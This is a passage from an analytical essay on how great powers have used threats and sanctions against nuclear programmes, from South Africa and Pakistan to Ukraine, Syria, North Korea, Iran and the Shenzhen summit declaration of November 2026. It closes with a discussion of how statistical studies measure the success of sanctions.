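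Carter wanted more than three assurances. Brzezinski (1977) informed Vance in *South Africa* that Carter had approved a demand in early September that South Africa join the NPT and open its enrichment plant to inspectors. In return, the United States would supply fuel for Koeberg. South Africa did not accept the offer. In November the Security Council made an arms embargo mandatory, and in 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to countries without full-scope safeguards. South Africa completed its first device with a uranium core in November 1979. By 1989 it had six devices and parts of a seventh.

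*I at Least Want to Be Guilty* argues that South African leaders took the threats seriously but did not believe that giving in would end the punishment. Other governments demanded that South Africa both join the NPT and abolish apartheid, and they often used the same penalties to press both demands. The leaders therefore expected to be punished over apartheid even if they joined the NPT. André Buys, an engineer who later chaired Armscor's group on nuclear strategy, described the reasoning after 1977: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

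The sixth condition set out earlier is that the outsider must believe compliance will bring relief. There is good evidence that this condition was not met for South Africa in the 1980s. The sanctions law that Congress passed in 1986 over President Reagan's veto included nuclear restrictions among its measures against apartheid. That year an American envoy told Pik Botha that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform, whatever South Africa did about the NPT.

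The argument is less convincing for 1977. P. W. Botha, then defence minister, asked in July for guidelines on producing nuclear weapons, before Brezhnev wrote to Carter. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that South African sources disagree about whether the decision to build a deterrent came in 1974, 1977 or 1978. Some of those who say foreign hostility drove South Africa to build it worked on the programme themselves, and they have an obvious reason to prefer that account.

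In 1981 Reagan briefly separated the two demands on South Africa, majority rule and signing the NPT, by letting Pik Botha know that he was not insisting on majority rule. Botha still did not want to sign the NPT, because this would "terminate the speculation about South Africa's possession of the bomb", and he thought that speculation had great value as a deterrent. Reagan agreed to help with fuel for Koeberg, and Botha promised only that South Africa would not test without first consulting Washington. But Reagan was also relaxing the pressure, so we cannot infer from this episode how South Africa would have responded to a severe threat combined with a believable promise of relief.

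South Africa could also replace part of what the Americans withheld. It mixed its own enriched uranium with uranium bought from China, outside international safeguards, and used the mixture as fuel at Koeberg. It bought machine tools and furnaces through secret networks in Europe and the United States. Nuclear export controls did not cover most of these items, although selling them breached the wider sanctions against apartheid.

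The bomb was also cheap. The weapons programme cost about 10 million rand a year in the early 1980s and 20 to 25 million rand ($6 to $7 million at the 1994 exchange rate) by the end of the decade. By one estimate, financial sanctions cost South Africa $15 to $27 billion. They could do the country great harm without making the weapons unaffordable, so they could stop the programme only if those imposing them offered ministers something in exchange for ending it. When ministers reviewed the programme in September 1985, while creditors were calling in their loans, they dropped plans for plutonium and kept the limit of seven weapons, but did not consider signing the NPT.

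### Why South Africa disarmed

In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed that Cuban troops would leave Angola. F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989, and his government decided in November to stop making nuclear weapons. On 26 February 1990, less than a month after legalising the African National Congress (ANC), he ordered the existing weapons dismantled. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 but did not admit to having built the weapons until March 1993.

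The peace in Angola removed the threat that officials had given as their reason for building the bomb. That does not seem to have been enough to end the programme, because President P. W. Botha stayed in power for another eight months without cancelling it. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* accepts the usual view that the coming end of apartheid was the immediate cause of the programme's end, since white leaders did not want to leave the weapons to an ANC-led government. *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman 2001) examines the politics of South African organisations alongside security and international pressure.

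International pressure probably contributed to South Africa's disarmament mostly through opposition to apartheid. The weapons had become an obstacle to restoring normal relations with other countries, but only a government that was already ending apartheid could expect disarmament to restore those relations. Pressure over the weapons themselves had a smaller effect. Hal Brands, in Maddux and Macdonald, thinks it helped to keep the weapons secret, but secrecy also suited South Africa. It planned to reveal them only in an emergency, to make Western governments come to its aid.

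### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan began work on a nuclear weapon after China's 1964 test. It joined the NPT, but it also bought a Canadian research reactor similar to the one that produced the plutonium for India's test. It then looked for a way to separate plutonium. In 1973 it gave up a plan to buy a reprocessing plant from a West German company after Washington objected, and built a small laboratory instead.

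In September 1976, after reports that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing fuel, the American ambassador warned its premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, that this put nuclear cooperation at risk. Taiwan promised to give up reprocessing. American officials still had doubts, and in 1977 they made Taiwan dismantle its reprocessing laboratory and temporarily shut down a reactor.

Taiwan later resumed some of the work. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of its nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then had Taiwan close the reactor permanently. American pressure succeeded, but it took three rounds over fifteen years, and the last depended on a spy. If Washington had stopped monitoring Taiwan after winning the 1976 promise, it might have faced a Taiwanese bomb in the 1990s.

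Park Chung-hee, South Korea's military ruler, began to seek a nuclear bomb after President Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions in the country in 1971. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from a French company and a research reactor from Canada. The American threats and promises that Verdier describes went beyond nuclear supplies. Washington linked the plant to American financing for a power reactor and warned that the whole security relationship was at stake. Canada withdrew the research reactor, and South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the French plant in January 1976.

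Brands asks whether the American guarantee or the American troops restrained South Korea. The timing suggests that the troops did, since Park became interested in a bomb when soldiers left in 1971, while the alliance treaty was still in force. South Korean officials hinted at nuclear weapons again after Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw the remaining ground forces, a plan he suspended two years later. Some research also continued after the cancellation. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982.

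The United States did not need a rival's help to press South Korea or Taiwan because neither government had another protector. The Soviet Union and China backed North Korea, and China claimed Taiwan as its own territory. Cold War divisions thus left both governments without the rival patron whose shelter Anderson and colleagues warn about. This happened without any agreement between Washington and Moscow, and a Soviet promise not to shelter South Korea would have added almost nothing.

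Taiwan and South Korea both tried to buy from Western companies, and the American position would have been weaker if Canada, France and West Germany had insisted on selling. Washington could settle the matter with these three countries because they were its allies.

The threat was also easier to believe than the one against South Africa. Taiwan and South Korea already had American arms and reactor fuel, and South Korea had American troops. If they stopped their programmes, they would keep what they had, without having to trust a hostile government to lift sanctions later.

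But a patron that controls an ally by threatening to leave also reminds the ally that it could be abandoned. An ally that depends on its patron for defence has more to lose by defying it, but may want a bomb for the same reason. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980 as part of its opening to China, and Taiwan's renewed work on a bomb in the following decade is consistent with a fear of abandonment.

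### Pakistan

Pakistan lost a war with India in 1971, along with the territory that became Bangladesh. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who took power afterwards, started a nuclear weapons programme early in 1972. India's nuclear test in 1974 made the programme more urgent.

Pakistan first pursued plutonium. In March 1976 France agreed to supply a reprocessing plant under international safeguards. That August Henry Kissinger offered Bhutto attack aircraft if he gave up the plant and warned that Congress might otherwise cut off aid. Bhutto refused. France grew uneasy and proposed to redesign the plant so that it would not yield pure plutonium. Pakistan rejected the change, and France withdrew in 1978, after the French company had already handed over much of the design.

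France's withdrawal closed one route to a bomb, but Pakistan was already well along another. A. Q. Khan had brought stolen centrifuge designs home at the end of 1975, and Pakistan was building an enrichment plant at Kahuta. In April 1979 Carter cut off most aid to Pakistan under a law aimed at countries that imported enrichment equipment without accepting full safeguards.

The aid was small, and the United States had sold Pakistan few weapons since its 1965 war with India. Unlike in South Korea, Washington had no troops in Pakistan that it could threaten to withdraw. Pakistan continued its programme through the eight months before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, so the later change in American policy cannot be the only reason the pressure failed.

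After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed to send arms to the resistance through Pakistan. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". Reagan offered $3.2 billion over six years and the sale of 40 F-16 fighters, and Congress suspended the sanctions on Pakistan. Pakistan now depended on American money and arms far more than it had in 1979, but the United States was unwilling to withhold them.

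China was helping Pakistan at the same time. It provided a bomb design and, by Khan's account, enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. The United States was working with China against the Soviet Union, so it had a second reason to avoid a quarrel over the programme.

Congress tried to restore a limit in 1985 with the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush certified this every year through 1989, despite growing evidence to the contrary. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush refused to certify, which stopped the aid and the delivery of more F-16s that Pakistan had ordered.

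By 1990 the United States was asking Pakistan to give up the ability to make bombs, a harder demand than in 1979, when Pakistan would have had to give up a plant that was not yet working. Pakistani leaders also had reason to doubt that American policy depended on their behaviour, since Washington had overlooked the programme while it needed Pakistan and punished Pakistan once it no longer did. They kept the weapons and tested them in 1998, after India had tested again.

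Pressure on Pakistan failed for different reasons at different times. In the 1970s, Pakistan depended too little on the states pressing it, and the Americans were slow to recognise the importance of its enrichment programme. American priorities changed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and China's help could have undermined the sanctions even if Washington had kept them. Washington reimposed sanctions in 1990, too late to stop the programme.

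### Comparing the four cases

| | South Africa | Taiwan | South Korea | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dependence on the powers pressing it** | Low for security, higher for reactor fuel and finance | High for arms and reactor fuel | High for troops, arms and finance | Low in 1979, high in the 1980s |
| **Backfilling** | Uranium from China and equipment from private sellers | Little, after Western suppliers held back | Little, after Canada and France gave up their sales | A bomb design and uranium from China, parts from Western companies |
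| **Rival priorities** | Resisting Soviet influence in Africa, and ending apartheid | The American opening to China | Carter's plan to withdraw troops | The war in Afghanistan |
| **Timing** | Before South Africa had material for a bomb, then throughout production | Before a weapon, in several rounds | Before the reprocessing plant was built | Late against enrichment, suspended in the 1980s and resumed in 1990 |
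| **Result** | Test abandoned in 1977, six bombs built, all dismantled in 1990–91 | No bomb | No bomb | Bomb |

Taiwan and South Korea, the two governments that depended on American protection throughout, did not build the bomb, and the other two did. This does not show that dependence decided the outcome, because Taiwan and South Korea also differed from the others in having no alternative patron, foreign suppliers that were mostly American allies, and less need for a bomb because of American protection. Four cases are too few to separate these influences. A highly dependent ally that a rival power was ready to arm would be a much better test of whether dependence alone is enough, but none of the four fits that description.

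These cases also give little evidence on how well joint pressure works when both rivals have something to withhold. South Africa comes closest, but the Soviet Union contributed mostly information and publicity, and the successful effort lasted seventeen days and was aimed at little more than getting South Africa to abandon a test. No government in this group faced lasting penalties from both superpowers combined with a believable promise of relief.

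The cases are useful mainly for ruling out simple rules. Taiwan and South Korea show that a leading power can sometimes stop a nuclear programme without a rival's cooperation. In South Africa's case, rival powers agreed to oppose the programme, caught it early and won a public promise, but the country still produced enough uranium for seven weapons. Pakistan in the 1980s shows that a state can depend heavily on a leading power and still disobey it.

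## The record since 1991: Ukraine, Syria, North Korea and Iran

After the Cold War, the leading powers could work together more openly to put pressure on other countries. Their rivalry had often paralysed the UN Security Council, but the Council could now order sanctions, and Russia and China often voted with the United States. The powers agreed on what to demand of Ukraine, Syria, North Korea and Iran, but in each case their interests later diverged, and only some of what they had achieved lasted.

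### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Ukrainian troops guarded the weapons, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine could probably have taken full control eventually, because its factories had built some of the missiles. But it had no plant for enriching uranium or making new warheads, and it depended on Russia for reactor fuel, oil and gas.

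The United States and Russia both wanted Russia to be the only Soviet successor state with nuclear weapons. Russia did not want a nuclear-armed neighbour, and it would not bring START I, its arms reduction treaty with the United States, into force until Ukraine joined the NPT. Ukraine promised in 1992 to join as a non-nuclear state. The following year its parliament attached conditions that would have let Ukraine keep more than half of the warheads. Some members wanted a deterrent against Russia, while others wanted more in return for giving up the warheads.

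Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk agreed the terms in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send all its nuclear warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return for the uranium inside them, Russia would begin by supplying 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium as fuel for Ukraine's power stations. The United States would advance Russia $60 million to cover its costs and give Ukraine at least $175 million to help it dismantle the weapons. The exchange took place in stages, so neither side had to deliver everything before the other.

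The three governments kept two of the terms in private letters. Ukraine agreed to finish transferring its warheads by 1 June 1996, a date it did not want to announce at home. Russia agreed to cancel some of Ukraine's energy debt in return for the short-range weapons it had removed in 1992. The last warheads left Ukraine on schedule. Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had also inherited Soviet weapons, gave theirs up too.

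Ukraine also wanted protection. When it joined the NPT in December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which they promised to respect its borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They agreed to consult if questions arose about these promises. Their promise to seek help for Ukraine from the Security Council covered only aggression involving nuclear weapons. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have implied a duty to fight.

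Russia seized Crimea in early 2014 and backed a separatist war in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for the consultations promised in the Budapest Memorandum, but Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, refused to meet his Ukrainian counterpart. Lavrov later claimed that the memorandum forbade only a nuclear attack, which its text contradicts. Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution on Crimea in March 2014 and another on its full-scale invasion in February 2022.

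The memorandum was weak from the start because Russia, the state most likely to attack Ukraine, was one of the three states making the promises and could veto any Security Council action. The United States and Britain had promised very little beyond consultation. They and other Western governments chose to send Ukraine large quantities of weapons after 2022, but they could reverse that choice. After the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, Trump phoned European allies and cast sharp doubt on further military aid, according to a POLITICO report cited in ERR News' *Estonian experts*.

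Ukraine had good reasons to give up the warheads. In the 1990s it was nearly bankrupt, and keeping them would have brought joint pressure from the United States and Russia and given Russia a reason to attack before Ukraine could use them. Ukraine had more room to bargain over what it received in return. It gave up the weapons within about two years, but the promises it got had to hold indefinitely. Another government offered the same exchange would be wise to ask for something harder to withdraw, such as an alliance that stations foreign troops on its soil.

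We do not know how many governments have drawn this lesson. No state has left the NPT since 2014. European states that fear Russia have mostly asked for more protection. The Quincy Institute reports that Poland and Germany have called for forward deployments of American nuclear weapons and that France has offered new deterrence commitments to its non-nuclear allies.

### Syria

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, struck the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The United States estimated that the attack killed more than 1,400 people, though other counts were lower. President Obama blamed the Syrian government and threatened to bomb it, but he was struggling to win support in Congress. Russia, Syria's patron, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead.

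John Kerry, the US secretary of state, and Lavrov agreed on a framework in Geneva on 14 September. It set an unusually fast timetable:

- Syria would declare its stocks and sites within a week.
- Inspectors would begin work, and Syria would destroy its equipment for making and loading the chemicals, by November.
- Everything else would be gone by the middle of 2014.

The Security Council made the plan binding on 27 September in Resolution 2118. If Syria broke the terms, the Council would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force. But imposing them required another vote, so Russia could veto them.

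Syria disabled the declared equipment on time, but by early February 2014, when the last of the chemicals should have left the country, it had shipped only about 5 per cent of them. The last declared consignment sailed on 23 June. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the cargo, Russian and Chinese warships helped to escort them, and an American ship neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, somewhat more than American and Russian experts had expected.

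The United States could threaten to bomb Syria, and Russia could threaten to stop protecting it. Both powers also gained from Syria's compliance. Obama avoided a strike that he might have had to carry out without congressional approval, and Russia kept its client in power. President Bashar al-Assad avoided the attack by giving up weapons that had become a danger to him.

Assad had not declared everything, however. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning chemical weapons, kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration, which Syria amended repeatedly. Government forces also dropped chlorine on towns. Syria had been allowed to keep chlorine for industrial use, but the treaty forbids using it as a weapon. On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government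 and found that the sarin's chemistry matched Syria's stock.

The Security Council had set up this investigation unanimously in August 2015. A month later, Russia sent its air force to fight for Assad, so a finding against him damaged a wartime ally. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over earlier chlorine attacks, and that autumn Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the investigation, which then closed. The United States acted alone in response to Khan Shaykhun, firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. Britain and France joined it in further strikes in 2018, after a chlorine attack on Douma.

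Other governments avoided the veto by working through the OPCW, where no state has one. In 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff name those responsible for attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The OPCW could therefore keep identifying the attackers without Russia's consent, but only the Security Council could have ordered sanctions.

Assad fled to Russia in December 2024. Syria's new government invited OPCW inspectors back and gave them access that Assad had refused. The OPCW believes that more than 100 sites may have been involved in the chemical programme, far more than Assad declared. Its inspectors have taken samples, collected thousands of documents and interviewed people who worked on the weapons. Israel bombed suspected chemical sites within days of Assad's fall to keep their contents from extremists, and may have destroyed evidence. It is still unclear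 how much Assad held back in 2013.

The framework still achieved a good deal. It removed a large stock of mustard gas and nerve agent ingredients from a collapsing country where Islamic State was seizing territory. Most of the later attacks used chlorine, which is much less lethal than sarin. But finding the undeclared chemicals required the powers to cooperate for years, rather than the nine months they needed to remove the declared ones.

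### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 under Soviet pressure, as *Durable institution under fire?* notes. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions after each test, but until 2016 these mainly targeted arms, luxury goods and particular companies. Most of the economy could still trade with China, which accounted for about nine-tenths of North Korea's foreign trade.

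The Chinese government disliked the tests but did not want the regime to collapse, because that could send refugees into China and bring American troops closer to its border. North Korea then carried out two nuclear tests in 2016 and a third in September 2017, along with its first tests of missiles that might reach the United States. Donald Trump threatened war and began to penalise Chinese companies and a Chinese bank that dealt with North Korea. Beijing now had reason to fear American action as well as North Korean collapse, and it agreed to sanctions on whole industries.

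| Resolution | What prompted it | Main new limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2270, March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test | Ban on coal and iron exports, except for trade said to support "livelihoods" |
| 2321, November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | Coal exports limited to 7.5 million tonnes or about $400 million a year, whichever was lower |
| 2371, August 2017 | Long-range missile tests | Full ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
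| 2375, September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; refined oil imports limited to 2 million barrels a year |
| 2397, December 2017 | Another long-range missile test | Refined oil limited to 500,000 barrels a year and crude to 4 million; workers abroad to return within two years |

The exemption in the first of these resolutions was so wide that China bought more than 22 million tonnes of North Korean coal in 2016. The later limits had a far greater effect. According to Chinese customs figures, China's imports from North Korea fell from about $2.6 billion in 2016 to about $0.2 billion in 2018. Smugglers made up some of the difference, often by transferring cargo between ships at sea. In September 2017 China also refused an American request for a complete oil embargo, and the cap on crude left its supplies to North Korea roughly unchanged.

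In 2018 the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, stopped testing long-range missiles and met President Trump. At their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to close the main nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the UN Security Council lifted most of the sanctions it had imposed since 2016. Trump wanted more, and the talks failed. Kim's offer is good evidence that the sanctions hurt, but it did not include giving up the weapons he already had. The powers had applied their strongest pressure a decade after North Korea's first nuclear test, when they had to ask for much more than they would have earlier.

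China's full cooperation lasted only about two years. Once Kim began to negotiate in 2018, the danger of war receded, and China called for some of the sanctions to be eased. The Council had committed itself in Resolution 2397 to tighten the oil limits if North Korea fired another intercontinental missile. North Korea fired one in 2022, and the United States proposed cutting the refined oil limit by a quarter. Thirteen members voted in favour on 26 May, but China and Russia vetoed the proposal, the first time either had vetoed sanctions on North Korea.

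The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so a veto can block new sanctions but cannot lift the existing ones. The panel of experts that reported violations, however, had to be renewed every year. Russia vetoed its renewal on 28 March 2024, while China abstained, and the panel closed a month later. By then Russia was using North Korean shells and missiles in Ukraine, although the same sanctions forbade it to buy them. South Korea, Japan, the United States and eight other countries have since set up their own monitoring team, but it has no authority from the Council.

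The Quincy Institute says that Russia changed its policy because it depends on these arms, and that it has also supported North Korea's space programme. In June 2024 the two countries signed a mutual defence treaty, and that autumn North Korea sent more than 10,000 soldiers to fight for Russia. Researchers who tracked tankers by satellite estimated that Russia delivered over a million barrels of refined oil to North Korea that year, more than twice the legal limit. While China had weakened the pressure on North Korea mainly by enforcing the sanctions less strictly, Russia was now supplying what the sanctions were meant to withhold.

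### Iran

Iran had secretly built nuclear facilities while belonging to the NPT. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council ordered it to stop enriching uranium. Between 2006 and 2010 Russia and China voted for four rounds of sanctions on Iran. They weakened the drafts first, but their votes gave governments that wanted stricter sanctions a legal justification for imposing them.

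The United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from its financial system if they handled payments for Iranian oil, and the European Union stopped buying the oil. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than 1 million in 2013. These Western measures caused most of the damage, but China and Russia helped by not offsetting it. China reduced its oil purchases to keep its exemption from the American penalties, and Russia cancelled a sale of air defence missiles in 2010.

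Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany in July 2015. For fifteen years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power reactors, and stockpile no more than 300 kg of it. It also agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months. Russia shipped some 11 tonnes of enriched uranium out of Iran that December, and in January 2016 the UN, the United States and Europe lifted most of their nuclear sanctions.

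The negotiators expected that the powers might fall out, so they included a clause known as *snapback*. If a participant thought Iran was in serious breach, it could complain to the Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China gave up, for ten years, their power to stop these sanctions from returning.

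Snapback protected the deal's supporters against Iranian cheating and Russian or Chinese vetoes, but did not protect Iran against an American withdrawal. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. The renewed American sanctions also applied to foreign companies, so most European firms left Iran even though their governments still supported the agreement.

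Supporters of the withdrawal argued that stronger pressure would produce a better bargain. Iran waited about a year and then began to exceed the limits. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kg at that level. It had none when Trump left the deal. American sanctions had cost Iran a lot of money, but the United States no longer had the other powers' help, and Iran had learned that compliance might not bring lasting relief.

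China in particular gave Iran an alternative. According to the Quincy Institute, the two countries agreed in 2021 to cooperate for 25 years, and Chinese imports of Iranian oil have more than doubled from their pre-2020 level. Russia, which had helped negotiate the 2015 deal, started using Iranian drones in Ukraine in 2022 and later signed a partnership treaty with Tehran. Russia now had much the same reason to protect Iran as it had to protect North Korea.

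The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025, with Russia and China voting against. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions. Russia and China tried to keep the sanctions suspended but won only four votes in the Security Council, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

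The clause worked as intended, but it did not restore joint pressure. Russia and China treat the sanctions as void, and after their veto in September 2026 no UN experts monitor them. Even when a voting rule makes sanctions legally binding over a power's objections, that power can still buy oil and decline to search ships.

The American and Israeli war with Iran, which began in February 2026, also hurt countries with no part in the dispute. Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* reports that jet fuel prices in Singapore rose 70 per cent above their pre-war level, and that in October Asia was still importing 10 per cent less refined fuel than before the war. In November The Business Times' *Trump-Xi-Putin summit marks the start of the post-Western order* found no breakthrough on Iran in the talks between the American, Russian and Chinese leaders. The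 war has damaged Iran's nuclear plants, but nobody outside Iran can say how far it has delayed a bomb until inspectors can account for the enriched uranium.

### The case for trying again

In three of these four cases, the powers' cooperation broke down largely over something other than proliferation. Russia wanted Crimea from Ukraine, Assad's survival in Syria, and North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. Iran is the exception, because the United States abandoned the nuclear deal itself. The overall pattern fits Nuti's view that non-proliferation gave way to more urgent aims during the Cold War too.

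*Durable institution under fire?* agrees with Gheorghe that cooperation gets harder as the number of great powers grows, and finds signs of this in nuclear inspections. The United States presses its customers to accept an additional protocol, but Russia is financing reactors in Egypt, which refuses to accept one. The authors still doubt that Russia and China want more nuclear-armed states.

The Quincy Institute argues for renewed cooperation on the grounds that if Russia and China shield North Korea and Iran, American allies near Russia's and China's borders may get nuclear weapons too. Russia and China would also lose their privileged position under the NPT if the treaty collapsed. The United States would gain from cooperation as well, because states such as Iran and North Korea have never depended on American trade, and Russia and China can withhold things from them that Washington cannot.

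Before New START expired, the brief recommended that Washington accept a Russian offer to extend the treaty for a year, but Washington did not. The brief also proposed better hotlines and talks among all three powers on capping certain weapons at equal numbers. It reports that some sceptics think Russia and China have broken or stretched too many agreements to be trusted. Others think the two will not trust the United States, which has left the Iran deal and a treaty on medium-range missiles and bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

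The brief correctly answers that the powers made many of their past agreements when relations were bad, but in the 1960s Moscow wanted something that only Washington could deliver, a West Germany without the bomb. China may have a similar interest today in keeping Japan and South Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. That gives Beijing a reason to want the United States to restrain its allies, but a weaker reason to press North Korea, unless Washington makes its restraint of those allies conditional on that pressure. The argument is weakest for Russia, which would have to give up North Korean help in a war it is still fighting.

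### The declaration of 19 November 2026

Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump held the first summit of their three countries' leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The text they issued, given in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three concern UN reform, supplies of refined petroleum, and a warning to the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. The fourth covers nuclear weapons in two sentences.

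In the first sentence the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed in 1985. In the second they promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They set no date and named no negotiators. They did not mention the NPT, the IAEA, Iran or North Korea, and none of them promised to withhold anything from a country outside the group or to stop protecting one.

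This was less than Washington had wanted. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese FM had 'positive' call with Marco Rubio*, the State Department had named "denuclearization" as a goal for the leaders' talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that China's foreign minister promised further coordination at working level, while Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply. (Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.)

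Russian officials soon lowered expectations further. The day after the summit, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no grounds to say that formal talks would begin, either with Washington or among all three countries, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). A week after the summit, Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026) quoted Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov as saying no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet, though the foreign ministries could arrange further steps themselves.

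The public discussion has mostly been about the powers' own arsenals. Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). AMAC's *Trump, Xi, Putin Hold First Nuclear Summit Amid Global Tensions* cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China has about 620 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each. The Arms Control Association sees a possible opening because Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

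*From declaration to feasibility*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, calls the nuclear language "modest but welcome". It suggests that the three powers could start by notifying one another before missile launches, and that China could open a round-the-clock centre for crisis messages like those in Washington and Moscow. Even these small steps may be hard, since China held arms control talks with the United States in November 2023 but then suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan.

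Such measures would make war between the powers less likely but would not restrain other countries. To do that, the three governments would have to reverse some of what they have done since 2018. For example, Russia and China could let the Security Council's committee on Iran appoint a chair, or Russia could allow the experts on North Korea to return. Neither step would require a new treaty, so both would be fairly easy ways to show that the promise about proliferation was serious.

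The best case for the summit is that the three powers had no joint channel when New START expired in February. Eurasia Review's commentator makes this argument but concludes that the summit will matter only if, among other things, the powers name negotiators at the G20 meeting in Florida in December. The Chinese scholar Zhu Feng, quoted in Adevărul's *Cum se vede de la Beijing*, also thinks the declaration's importance will depend on whether concrete measures follow.

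Smaller states objected more to three powers meeting to discuss the world without them than to the nuclear promise. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called it a colossal mistake for large countries to think they could decide everyone's fate, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Ce au pus la cale Trump, Putin și Xi*. In ERR News' *Estonian MEP*, the Estonian politician Sven Mikser took seriously the danger of a deal made without Ukraine, but added that nobody could divide the country while it kept fighting and Europe kept supporting it. The Business Times reports that Tommy Koh, formerly Singapore's ambassador to the UN, found the declaration "absurd".

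India had rejected the treaty that the superpowers wrote in the 1960s. *Shenzhen Declaration carves clear tasks for middle powers like India* (2026), an editorial in The New Indian Express, noted that the pledge on nuclear risks was far softer than the United States had wanted. The editorial called for India to have a say in the rules that replace the old order, but did not call for it to reject the declaration.

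## Statistical studies: does outside pressure reduce proliferation?

Case histories mostly cover governments that had already alarmed the leading powers. But pressure may have had its largest effect on governments that considered building a bomb and decided the penalties would be too heavy. Those decisions leave few documents, so political scientists have looked for this effect by comparing many states over several decades.

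### Why sanctions look useless

In *Stopping the Bomb*, a book on American non-proliferation policy, Nicholas Miller counts 22 cases of sanctions against a nuclear weapons programme that had already begun. The sanctions succeeded in three, or about 14 per cent. Matthew Fuhrmann, who reviews the book in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), calls this a "pretty dismal success rate" but agrees with Miller that it is a poor guide to whether sanctions work.

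Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that governments with a lot to lose from sanctions foresee them and never start a programme. Sanctions therefore fall mainly on governments that expected them and went ahead anyway.

The count can be misleading. Suppose that twenty governments want a bomb, and that fourteen of them depend heavily on the power that threatens them while six hardly depend on it.

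| | Would start if nobody threatened them | Start despite the threat | Stop once sanctioned | Keep building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent governments | 14 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Insulated governments | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 20 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

The one dependent government that starts a programme mistakes the threat for a bluff, and it gives up when the sanctions begin. Together, the threat and the sanctions cut the number of programmes from twenty to six, a fall of 70 per cent. A study of the sanctions alone would show only one success in seven attempts, which is also 14 per cent.

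The same seven attempts and one success could have occurred even if threats deterred nobody. The other thirteen dependent governments might never have wanted a bomb, because the power they depend on also protects them. To distinguish deterrence from lack of interest, we need a period in which the threat changed and dependence did not.

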